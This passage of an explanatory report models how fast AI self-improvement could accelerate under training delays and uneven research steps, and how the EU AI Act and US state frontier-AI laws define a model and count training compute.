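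Named releases don't necessarily follow either loop, because self-improvement depends on the model that does the research, whether or not it has a public name.

The theorem doesn't determine which loop will matter most, because that depends on how much improvement the quick loops can produce. Ord expects them to run out of gains soon, which seems right for scaffolds but less clear for reinforcement learning on an existing base model. OpenAI's o1 improved greatly through such training, probably with much less compute than its base model had needed. If loops of that kind can keep producing gains, the relevant minimum time per loop may be a few weeks instead of the many months a large pre-training run takes. Growth would still not be singular, but the final exponential would be much steeper.

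### How much the difference matters

Forecasters have previously relied on smooth curves that reach infinity in finite time. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted such a curve to one to two thousand years of world population data, and as Li and colleagues recall, it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. On this curve, population doubles whenever the remaining time halves. In 1960, with 66 years to go, the doubling time was a feasible 33 years. Ten years before the end, it would have been five years, which is impossible for a species that takes well over a decade to reach adulthood. Growth slowed long before then because people had fewer children.

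Few people who use such equations for AI expect capability to become infinite either. Most expect the equations to stop applying at some point, and Ord lists several possible ceilings. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world. Chips have physical limits, neural networks may fall short of the best possible algorithms, and some skills may lack training data. An explosion could also stall much earlier because of weaknesses in the AI that started it.

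An infinite *A* can also be unremarkable, depending on what *A* measures. If *A* is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, *A* becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes on that kind of task. Ord warns that METR's time horizon is a similar measure. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like METR's, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

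Changing only the scale on which progress is measured, by contrast, does not affect whether growth is singular, because if a quantity passes every finite level by some date, so does its logarithm. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially over the same period. Forecasters could disagree about whether to call this progress linear or exponential, but neither kind of growth is singular.

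A smooth equation can fit a stepwise process very closely over a finite range. In the example with a one-month floor, setting *r* to about 1.152 and choosing a suitable *k* gives a curve that passes exactly through the end of each of the first 24 turns. The curve stops fitting only after capability has grown 17-million-fold. If the floor were one day, the same curve would work for 56 turns. A forecaster estimating when capability will be a thousand times higher can safely use the smooth equation, because the steps shift the answer by at most one turn.

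The danger comes from extending the curve past the floor, because the curve's earlier shape would not reveal the floor. Ord makes the general point that growth over a limited period can neither prove nor rule out a singularity unless the forecaster already knows the form of the equation. Suppose capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. Under the power equation, this acceleration would point to a singularity. But if the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, capability is about 310 times as high after a year and never reaches a singularity.

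So ruling out a singularity offers little reassurance about safety. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) studies a loop with a fixed delay and a ceiling on capability. It divides how much a gain in capability boosts later research by how quickly research gets harder. This ratio works like the reproduction number of an epidemic, and when it is above 1, the effects of a gain grow with each pass through the loop. If the ratio is 2 and the delay is six months, those effects can at most double every six months, however much compute or money a developer adds.

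Although Burtsev's model has no singularity, capability can still rise very suddenly in it. His scenarios use a six-month delay and a capability scale that ends at 1, with artificial general intelligence at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. If AI gave no help with research, getting from 0.5 to 0.8 would take 72 years. In the scenario with the strongest feedback, it takes 0.45 years, or just over five months. That is less than one turn of the loop, because gains from earlier turns are still arriving. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to show a range of outcomes, so the figure isn't a forecast.

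## How do training delays and step sizes change forecast dates and warning time?

In a software intelligence explosion, AI would speed up AI progress by improving software, without matching growth in hardware. Many forecasts of such an explosion leave out the time it takes to train new models, about three months for the largest. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, estimates how much difference this delay makes. It concludes that retraining would slow an explosion but not prevent it, though its two methods give very different figures for the slowdown.

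### One extra doubling

Davidson measures acceleration by how many times software must double before the pace of progress doubles. Software has doubled, roughly, when a developer can train an equally capable model with half the compute. Davidson's median estimate, which leaves retraining aside, is about five doublings, but the true number could be as low as two or higher than ten. With five doublings, each one takes about 13 percent less time than the one before.

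With retraining, the developer has to improve the software and then train a new AI with it in each round, so a round takes half as long only if both tasks do. Five doublings of software make the research twice as fast, but the training run still lasts three months. To halve the run, the developer can use a sixth doubling, this time of training efficiency, to train an equally good model in half the time instead of a better model in the same time. The pace of progress therefore doubles after six doublings of software rather than five.

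In a smooth model with a given starting pace, the time to a singularity is proportional to the number of times software must double before the pace of progress doubles. If retraining raises that number from five to six, the singularity takes 20 percent longer to arrive. If software had to double only once, retraining would raise the number to two and the explosion would take twice as long. Retraining therefore causes the largest proportional slowdown in the most extreme scenarios.

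This argument overstates the delay by assuming that research and training alternate, when in practice researchers keep improving software during a run. But it may also understate the delay by assuming that halving the computation halves the training time. That is true only if the developer can still spread the work efficiently over all its chips, and Davidson warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if it can't.

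In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) added the extra doubling to a simulation that starts when AI can do all AI research, and the results hardly changed. The chance of at least three years of progress within one year was 57 percent with retraining and 56 percent without, and the chance of at least ten years was 19 percent with retraining and 17 percent without. They consider at most one significant figure meaningful, so these differences are noise or close to it.

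Their choice of parameters explains much of this. The text gives five doublings as a rough median, but the simulation's median values imply about 20, and going from 20 to 21 makes little difference. In many runs, progress also slows over time. The adjustment makes it slow more gently in those runs, because slower research leaves more time for training. The simulation also has a ceiling, so no run reaches infinity.

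### Three times as long in a spreadsheet

Davidson's other method, a spreadsheet model, gives a much longer delay. The model starts when a developer finishes training an AI that can do all AI research, after a run of 100 days and 10²⁹ FLOP. The developer then uses half its compute to find better algorithms and the other half to keep training the same AI. The AI's productivity as a researcher rises in proportion to its total effective training compute, in which each operation counts for more as algorithms improve.

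After 60 days, each new operation adds as much to the total as four did at the start. But the AI had already trained for 100 days, so the total rises only from 10²⁹ to 1.6 × 10²⁹ over those 60 days. It reaches 2.5 × 10²⁹ after 100 days and 1.3 × 10³⁰ after 200. The note is rough, and its text gives a hundredfold increase after 200 days, while its table shows a thirteenfold increase.

For comparison, in a version without retraining, all the compute goes to research and every improvement takes effect immediately. The table shows how many months each version takes to reach infinity.

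| Doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | 30-day initial run | 100-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | – | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

With three doublings, retraining stretches a 5-month explosion to 16 months if the initial run took 100 days, and to 10 months if it took 30. Some of this delay comes from giving research only half the compute, which by itself should stretch 5 months to about 10. With a 30-day initial run, sharing the compute, rather than waiting for training, seems to account for nearly all of the delay.

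The two methods differ because they rest on different assumptions about the period before AI takes over the research. In the six-doublings argument, developers shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, so the runs are already short by then. In the spreadsheet, the latest run still took 100 days, even though software is improving about ten times as fast as it did in early 2025. Davidson therefore thinks the spreadsheet fits better if research is automated suddenly, and the six-doublings argument fits better if it is automated gradually.

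Recent evidence somewhat supports the spreadsheet. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. They still put training runs at three months or more, although that figure comes from a 2025 analysis. If automation continues at this speed, developers may have little time to shorten their runs first.

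Davidson concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs have already shrunk to a month or less, or developers find large improvements that need no retraining.

### Improvements that skip the training run

The spreadsheet leaves out improvements that need no retraining, such as better prompts and tool use, and ways of running the same model on fewer chips. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques that raise a model's performance after its main training. For each one, they estimated how much more training compute an unimproved model would have needed to score as well. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one. Any extra training they required typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original run.

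One technique has a second model rate 100 candidate answers to a mathematics problem and submit the best. On one test, this improved performance as much as using more than 26 times the training compute would have. The additional training took about 0.05 percent as much compute as the original run, but producing each answer took 200 times as much compute as before.

These gains were often narrow. Training a model to follow instructions improved its results on instruction-following tests more than a 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have, but it didn't help on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they couldn't say how much the techniques would achieve together. Developers have also used up some of the gains since then. Step-by-step reasoning, which was a prompting technique in the 2023 review, became part of training with o1.

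Improvements of this kind could plausibly bring the start of an explosion forward by months, but nobody has shown that they could sustain one. Chan and colleagues list repeated post-training of the same model as a possible way around long runs, but say it is unclear how far this can go.

### A delay that never shrinks

Li and colleagues studied a stricter case in October 2026, in which every improvement takes a fixed time *D* to reach the AI that does the research. Their equation is

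d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *A*(*t*)^(1 − β) · (*k* · *A*(*t* − *D*))^λ.

*A*(*t*) is the quality of the newest software, and *A*(*t* − *D*) is the quality of the older software already in use. As before, λ describes the returns to extra researchers, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. *c* and *k* are constants.

Any delay above zero rules out singular growth, however high the returns. The proof divides time into windows of length *D*, the delay. If *D* is three months, AI that existed before the start does all the research for the first three months. Its quality is finite, so it makes only finite progress. The software it produces then does the research in the next window, again with a finite result. Every date is a finite number of windows away, so capability is finite on every date.

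Growth is still extraordinarily fast. In the long run, the logarithm of *A* grows by a factor of λ/β in each period of length *D*. Li and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from Chan and colleagues, who averaged estimates for three subfields of AI. This gives a ratio of 1.386, which is nearly the same as the exponent *r* = 1.39 in the smooth equation but measures something different. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of capability doubles about every 6.4 months. If capability had already grown to 100 times its starting level, it would reach 10,000 times that starting level after one doubling of the logarithm and 100 million times after the next.

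Solving the equation numerically shows how much the delay changes finite dates. In the table, progress starts at a pace equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, and time zero is the moment AI does all AI research.

| Growth in capability | Months with no delay | Months with a 3-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 9.9 | 16 |
| Thousandfold | 15.5 | 33 |
| Millionfold | 16.6 | 43 |
| Infinite | 16.7 | Never |

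When the version without a delay reaches infinity, the delayed version has grown about tenfold. The 6.4-month figure is a long-run limit that growth approaches slowly. For example, going from a thousandfold to a millionfold, which doubles the logarithm, takes more than ten months.

### Why only one of the models reaches infinity

Davidson's spreadsheet reaches infinity even with retraining, but Li and colleagues prove that their delayed equation never does. Both results are correct given their different assumptions about how training time changes as algorithms improve.

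In the delayed equation, the delay stays at three months even when algorithms are a million times better. The spreadsheet has no fixed delay. Its training is continuous, so each operation makes the AI a little better as soon as the chips perform it, and better algorithms make each operation more effective. If algorithms become a thousand times as efficient, training that used to take 100 days takes 2.4 hours. The loop can therefore keep shortening towards zero, as Ord's theorem requires for a singularity. Ord also considers equations with a delay and likewise concludes that a fixed delay prevents a singularity and one that shrinks fast enough allows it.

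In the note's spreadsheet, the AI keeps everything it has already learned, so the spreadsheet doesn't model training from scratch, despite the note's title. The researcher Ege Erdil built a version in which each new model has to start again. The proof by Li and colleagues applies only if every improvement in the AI workforce passes through the delay. It doesn't cover a system that can also improve instantly, for example through better tools for a model already in use.

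The disagreement can also be framed as whether an obstacle lengthens each step by a percentage or by a fixed time. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of good training data would make every stage harder by about the same proportion, so progress would be slower but still accelerate. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 24 percent less time than the one before. All the doublings together take about 19 months. If each takes 50 percent longer, the total is about 28.5 months. If each takes three months longer, the total grows without limit as the doublings continue.

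Training probably contains both kinds of delay. Better algorithms reduce computation proportionally. But a run has to update the weights in order, testers need time with the finished model, and a company may impose a wait, as Anthropic does with its 14 days. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much such processes would slow progress. If training time shrinks for a while and then reaches a minimum, Davidson's model better describes the early part of an explosion, and the delayed equation better describes the later part.

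The two models differ less in their finite dates than in how they end. A training run of about three months makes the explosion take roughly three times as long in the spreadsheet and thousandfold growth take about twice as long in the delayed equation. A forecaster who ignores training time could therefore be wrong by a year or more under either model.

### How the size of each step spreads out the date

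Progress can also be uneven because ideas come in different sizes. In the main model of Li and colleagues, separate ideas arrive at random times, each idea multiplies capability by the same factor, and there is no training delay. The table shows how the size of ideas affects the date on which capability becomes infinite, in months after AI takes over all AI research. Every row starts at the same average pace, equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months.

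| Effect of one idea on capability | Average date | 5–95% range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | Practically zero |
| 10% better | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| Twice as good | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| Ten times as good | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

Li and colleagues describe these figures as illustrations of their theorems, not forecasts of AI development. The effect of step size is more informative than the dates. When each idea adds 1 percent, the first wait averages about two days, and random variation across hundreds of short waits mostly cancels out. When each idea doubles capability, the first wait averages 4.5 months, nearly a quarter of the whole explosion, and could easily be one month or ten.

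Larger steps push the average date back but also make a very early date more likely. Someone preparing for the worst case would care more about the 14 percent chance of an explosion within a year than about the two-month delay in the average date. That chance depends partly on how the model matches the starting pace across step sizes.

The forecast's relative uncertainty stays the same as the explosion approaches. When each idea doubles capability, the time left always averages about 4.2 times the current doubling time, with a 5 percent chance that it is less than about 2.1 times. A government that needs 12 months to put a safeguard in place and wants a 95 percent chance of finishing in time has to start while the doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. The model begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so the government would have to start before AI had taken over the research.

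Uncertainty about the returns to research matters even more than step size. For one of the three subfields, Chan and colleagues report a 90 percent interval for λ/β of 0.73 to 2.09. Li and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to that interval and found a 26 percent chance that the ratio is too low for a singularity. If it is high enough, the smooth model's median forecast is 17.3 months, with a 15 percent chance of more than five years and a 7 percent chance of more than ten. A forecast as narrow as 15.5 to 17.9 months would therefore be unjustified even if every idea were tiny.

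### How much warning is left

Step size also affects how early someone could tell accelerating progress from steady exponential growth. Li and colleagues designed a test that strongly favours the observer, who knows the exact arrival time of every idea, the starting rate, and how much each idea would speed up the next if progress were accelerating. After a set number of ideas, the observer decides once which kind of growth is happening, with at most a 5 percent chance of error in either case.

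| Effect of one idea | Ideas needed | Average month of decision | Average months left | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 9.4 to 10.8 |
| 10% better | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 4.4 to 6.9 |
| Twice as good | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.8 |
| Ten times as good | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

If each idea raises capability by 1 percent, the observer can decide when capability has grown less than fourfold and progress is about two-thirds faster than at the start. If each idea doubles capability, the observer can't decide until capability has grown 512-fold and progress is already more than ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues calculated that a tenfold speed-up would take about 17 months from the same starting point. In the doubling case, statistical confirmation comes after that speed-up, which is the event policymakers would most want to know about in advance.

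Large steps leave little warning of acceleration because the waits between ideas vary so much at random. If progress is accelerating and each idea doubles capability, the second wait should be 24 percent shorter than the first on average. But a single wait is often half or twice its average, so a 24 percent difference can't be detected at first. The evidence then grows roughly with the cube of the number of ideas, because there are more waits to compare and each later one differs more from what steady growth would produce. If each idea speeds up progress by only an eighth as much (on a logarithmic scale), an observer needs about four times as many ideas to tell whether progress is accelerating, but can do so after about half as much total acceleration.

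Real observers would do worse. They wouldn't know the starting rate, and Li and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that this alone would require about 1.6 times as many ideas. The test also assumes that any acceleration began when the record did and that the observer decides only once. Someone who checked again after every new idea would raise more false alarms than the table implies.

### What a record of releases can show

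Outsiders usually see releases, not individual improvements. Suppose a developer makes 1 percent improvements and bundles 50 of them into each release. On average, the first release comes after 2.9 months and the second 2.4 months later. Someone with a record of every improvement could identify the acceleration at around 6.6 months. By then, an outsider has seen only two releases, and the slightly shorter wait for the second could easily be chance.

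No analysis of the release dates can give a reliable answer sooner than the best analysis of the full record of when ideas arrived. In this example, those arrival times determine the release dates, so anyone with the full record could work out the release dates and run the same analysis. Statisticians call this the data-processing inequality, and it also applies to a quarterly average or a chart of the highest scores to date. The limit holds only for people who rely on that record. An outsider who also knows how much of the research AI is doing, or who can test internal models, has evidence that the example leaves out.

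A step in this model is one idea, which is also different from a release. Suppose each release doubles capability by combining about 70 ideas worth 1 percent each. The first row of each table still applies, so the 5 to 95 percent range for the date is 2.4 months wide, and someone inside the company could have ten months' warning. A forecaster who treated each release as one idea would instead use the row for doublings, which gives a range 22 months wide and less than two months' warning. Li and colleagues also point out that bundling ideas changes the pattern of the waits, so bundles of small ideas generally don't behave like single large ones.

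Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and treat uneven progress as smooth. A company that releases a new checkpoint every few hours might seem to improve steadily, even if most of its long-run progress comes from one large idea every year or so. Its frequent updates would then give little warning of the next big jump.

### How large are the steps?

Nobody has measured the size of these steps, and Li and colleagues say it has no direct empirical counterpart. The size also depends on what we choose to count as one idea. A new architecture could be counted as a single large step or as a long series of experiments that each contributed a little.

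The closest evidence comes from studies of past gains in training efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion article by Anson Ho, discusses one that compared an older type of network, the LSTM, with a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the total gain was more than 20,000-fold. Most of it came from the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The other innovations contributed very little, which suggests that a few large ideas account for most of the progress.

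But those two ideas didn't deliver their full value at once. The modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶, so the benefit grew as developers used more compute. One large idea can therefore produce years of fairly smooth gains. The study's largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so it had to extrapolate by five orders of magnitude. It also left out improvements in data, which Ho thinks may explain much of software progress, and which may well come in many small steps.

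These forecasts hold compute fixed. If large ideas help only as compute grows, progress might be much slower than past trends imply, and step size may not be the forecasts' main problem. Forethought accepts that this dependence on compute growth could plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion altogether.

The starting pace is also very uncertain. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. In the smooth model with the same returns, that interval alone would put the singularity 8 to 44 months after AI takes over the research. This is wider than the range for ideas that double capability, which is 9.7 to 31.9 months.

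## When does the law treat an updated model as a new one?

Forecasters can predict capability or research speed without referring to models, but a law that places duties on the most advanced AI has to specify in advance what triggers each duty. Most such laws set a compute threshold and apply extra rules to any model whose training compute exceeds it, so they have to define what counts as one model. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and later adds 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning. If the law treats the result as the same model, its total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP exceeds a threshold of 10²⁶. If the law treats it as a new model with its own count, both models stay below the threshold.

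The definition also affects how often a developer's duties recur. If every checkpoint counted as a new model, a company that updates its models as often as Cursor does could have to write several safety reports a day. If only a new pre-training run counted, a developer could keep improving an old model for years without having to write another.

### One pre-training run, one model

The European Union's AI Act has a special category, "systemic risk", for the most capable general-purpose models, which could do large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs there once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The provider, usually the company that developed the model and put it on the market, must then evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. According to the European Commission's *General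 FAQ*, a provider can challenge the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than its compute suggests. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

The European Commission, which enforces these rules, explained what it counts as one model in its July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, and whatever the provider later does to it, before or after release, continues the same model. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, describes the result as "never a new model".

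The public name therefore has no legal effect. If OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, as Epoch AI presumes, the two count as one model under the guidelines, even though OpenAI restarted its numbering at 1. GPT-4.5 came from a new pre-training run, so it counts as a different model, even though its version number rose by only 0.5.

Under this approach, regulators don't have to judge whether each update is large enough to matter. But a model can improve greatly without ever legally counting as new, so the EU relies on duties that continue throughout the model's life. Providers must keep their documentation current and assess systemic risk continuously, with more thorough assessments at intervals and before key decisions. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice adds detail on testing.

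The long lifecycle also affects deadlines. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this extension to their entire lifecycle. An older base model therefore keeps the later deadline even as its provider improves it, while a weaker model from a new pre-training run had to comply at once.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP or of learning that it will. Developers reserve chips well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before the large training run starts, and the notice may be due before then too. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider has to keep counting compute for the rest of the model's life.

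The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also change the 10²⁵ threshold, which dates from 2023. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

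### What goes into the total

As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 training examples with an AI system and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the data is publicly accessible. Compute used for evaluations doesn't count. If a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger "parent" model, a technique called distillation, the compute used to train the parent doesn't count either. Estimates may be off by up to 30 percent.

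One exclusion could become hard to apply once AI does the research. Providers may leave out compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as experiments that lead to a more efficient training method. Suppose an AI system runs 10²⁶ FLOP of experiments, finds a better architecture and uses it to train a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If people had learned the lesson, only the 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would count, which is below the EU threshold. Because an AI system learned it, the exclusion doesn't clearly apply. The guidelines don't address this case, but on a literal reading of the general rule the total could be about 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

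The Act is also unclear about some models that stay inside a company. The Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. A model used only to help design its successor could arguably fit either description.

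### When another firm does the training

The rule changes when a different company modifies the model. Under the Commission's rough test, that company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. Its paperwork covers only the modification, but if the original model was in the systemic-risk category, the new one is too, and the company takes on all the duties of that category.

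If a firm can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. This can be far stricter than a third of the compute actually used.

The Commission justifies the one-third rule on the grounds that a change that large should significantly alter the model's behaviour and create risks the original provider couldn't reasonably foresee. The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed threshold instead. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024) explains that the bill's final text would have covered a fine-tuned version of an already covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. For a base model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP,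 the EU's compute threshold would be about eleven times California's.

A modification can greatly improve a model while using less than a third of the original training compute. Epoch AI estimates that o1's extra training stayed below that threshold, so if another firm had done it, one of the largest capability gains of 2024 would not have met the test for a new model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports smaller cases from legal practice, in which institutions materially changed the capabilities of downloadable models with far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold for now and calls the test mainly forward-looking.

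### Three American laws on one template

California passed SB 53 in September 2025, New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to match it closely, and Illinois followed with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three share one core template. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a federal executive order set up a voluntary regime for "frontier models" but left the compute figure to the director of the National Security Agency.

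California, New York and Illinois all define a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Under California's SB 53 (2025), that total includes compute for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning ..." that the developer makes to an earlier model. New York's amending act (2026) and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same words. A developer therefore can't reset the total by giving an updated model a new name.

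A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains such a model or starts to. In California and New York, but not Illinois, the compute it intends to use also counts, so a company can become one on the first day of a run. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Smaller companies report basics such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large companies must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the laws define as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

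None of the laws defines "substantially modified". They require each large developer to publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so two companies could make similar updates and only one would have to file a report. This flexibility suits a field whose training methods change every year, but it lets companies decide how often they report. Smaller frontier developers must also file reports, but they don't have to publish how they decide.

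"Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so a model that only staff use requires no transparency report. Large developers must separately send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. They can propose another reasonable schedule, which needs the state's agreement in New York and Illinois but not in California. If the unreleased OpenAI model behind the mathematical results of October 2026 exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, this kind of duty would have applied to it before release. The public would not have seen the summary, because the laws keep these documents confidential.

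The table sorts the main duties by what triggers them.

| Trigger | EU | California | New York (from 2027) | Illinois (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model's compute | Over 10²⁵ FLOP: notify within two weeks, then assess and reduce risks | Over 10²⁶ FLOP: the model is a frontier model | Same as California | Same as California |
| A release | Documentation before the model reaches the market | Report on each new or substantially modified frontier model | Same as California | Same as California |
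| The developer's size | None | Over $500 million in revenue: publish and follow a safety framework | Same as California | Same as California, from 2028 |
| The calendar | Risk assessment throughout the model's life | Internal-use summary every three months, framework review every year | As California, plus a company disclosure statement every two years | As California, plus a disclosure statement every year and an outside audit every year from 2028 |
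| An incident | Report without undue delay | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |

The American release duties depend on developers dividing their work into recognisable versions, while the calendar duties apply whether or not they do. But systems can still change a lot in the three months between summaries. If a developer's systems doubled in capability every month, each summary would describe a system about eight times as capable as the last.

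The threshold also excludes most Claude models released in 2026, by McCandlish's account, so these laws would not require transparency reports for those releases. A developer with at least one model above the threshold must have a framework, but the framework has to cover only its frontier models. Crowell & Moring report that a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

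### One model, updated every month

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then adds 10²⁵ FLOP of training every month. It uses the model internally and doesn't release it.

| End of month | Total compute (FLOP) | Added training as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 0% |
| 1 | 7 × 10²⁵ | 17% |
| 2 | 8 × 10²⁵ | 33.3% |
| 3 | 9 × 10²⁵ | 50% |
| 4 | 10 × 10²⁵ | 67% |
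| 5 | 11 × 10²⁵ | 83% |

The total reaches 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of the fourth month and exceeds it as soon as the fifth begins. The model then becomes a frontier model in all three states, although the developer has released nothing and the model has barely changed since the day before. If the developer had planned these additions from the start, it would already have been a frontier developer in California and New York when pre-training began. Either way, it doesn't have to produce a transparency report, because it hasn't deployed the model. If its revenue is high enough, its safety framework must now cover the model, and any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use goes in its next quarterly summary.

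Under EU law, the fifth month has no special significance. The model passed 10²⁵ FLOP a sixth of the way through pre-training, and the provider should have foreseen this when it planned the run. If the provider puts the model on the market, the law will treat it as one model with one continuing set of duties, however many monthly updates follow.

Suppose another firm obtains the original weights and does exactly the same monthly training. Its training compute passes one third of the original model's as the third month begins, and if it offers the result in the EU, it becomes the provider of a new model. If it doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP applies, and it passes that after about ten days. The law would then count the original provider's updated versions as one model and the second firm's as another, even though the two firms'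 weights could be identical on every date.

This second firm's position under American law is less clear. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies which only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. Continued training goes well beyond those activities. California's law refers to compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that a firm counts only its own compute. On that reading, the second firm would need ten months of training to reach the threshold. But the definition of a frontier model includes the original training run, and a court could decide that the earlier compute counts too.

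Cumulative counting also treats developers differently when they use the same amount of compute. Over twelve months, the first developer uses 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP on its one model. A rival that divides the same amount equally between two pre-training runs has two models of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, both below the American threshold. The rival's second model might well be the best of the three, since a fresh run can benefit from everything its developer has learned, as OpenAI's Dota 2 agent Rerun did. A cumulative total is a good record of how much training a set of weights has received, but it is less useful for judging which of two models is more capable.

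### The case for regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan argued in July 2025 that laws should avoid these problems by applying to companies. They proposed entity-based regulation, in which features of the developer trigger the rules. Their sample trigger is spending more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planning to spend that much in the current one.

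Their argument includes a list of questions that anyone setting a compute threshold has to answer. One is whether all the compute that runs a model becomes training compute if the model keeps learning after deployment. If so, a popular model might pass any threshold just by answering users. The EU guidelines, which came out eleven days later, count compute that directly updates the weights. This would exclude ordinary use. Training on a model's own conversations is harder to classify, because the guidelines also count compute used to generate private synthetic data, and a model's replies to users might qualify.

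Another question is how the law should treat small models designed by large ones. Suppose a model above the threshold discovers a better architecture, and the developer uses that architecture to train a new model below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the new model should inherit the old one's legal status, and what should happen if people contributed much of the idea. The same questions arise if the new model designs another. The American laws count only the compute used to train and modify a model, so a sufficiently efficient successor would fall outside them even if it were more capable than its designer.

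New York's original *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered models distilled from a frontier model if the smaller model's compute cost more than $5 million. The amended act has no such clause. Even the original would not have covered a small model that a large model designed, if the small model wasn't trained on the large model's outputs.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask, "what counts as a new model?" A strict definition would require disclosures after every small adjustment, while a loose one could miss a dangerous change. They propose that a covered company disclose at regular intervals whether it has found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any system it is training, storing or using. Between those dates, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk, whether the company called it a new model, an update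 or a new training method.

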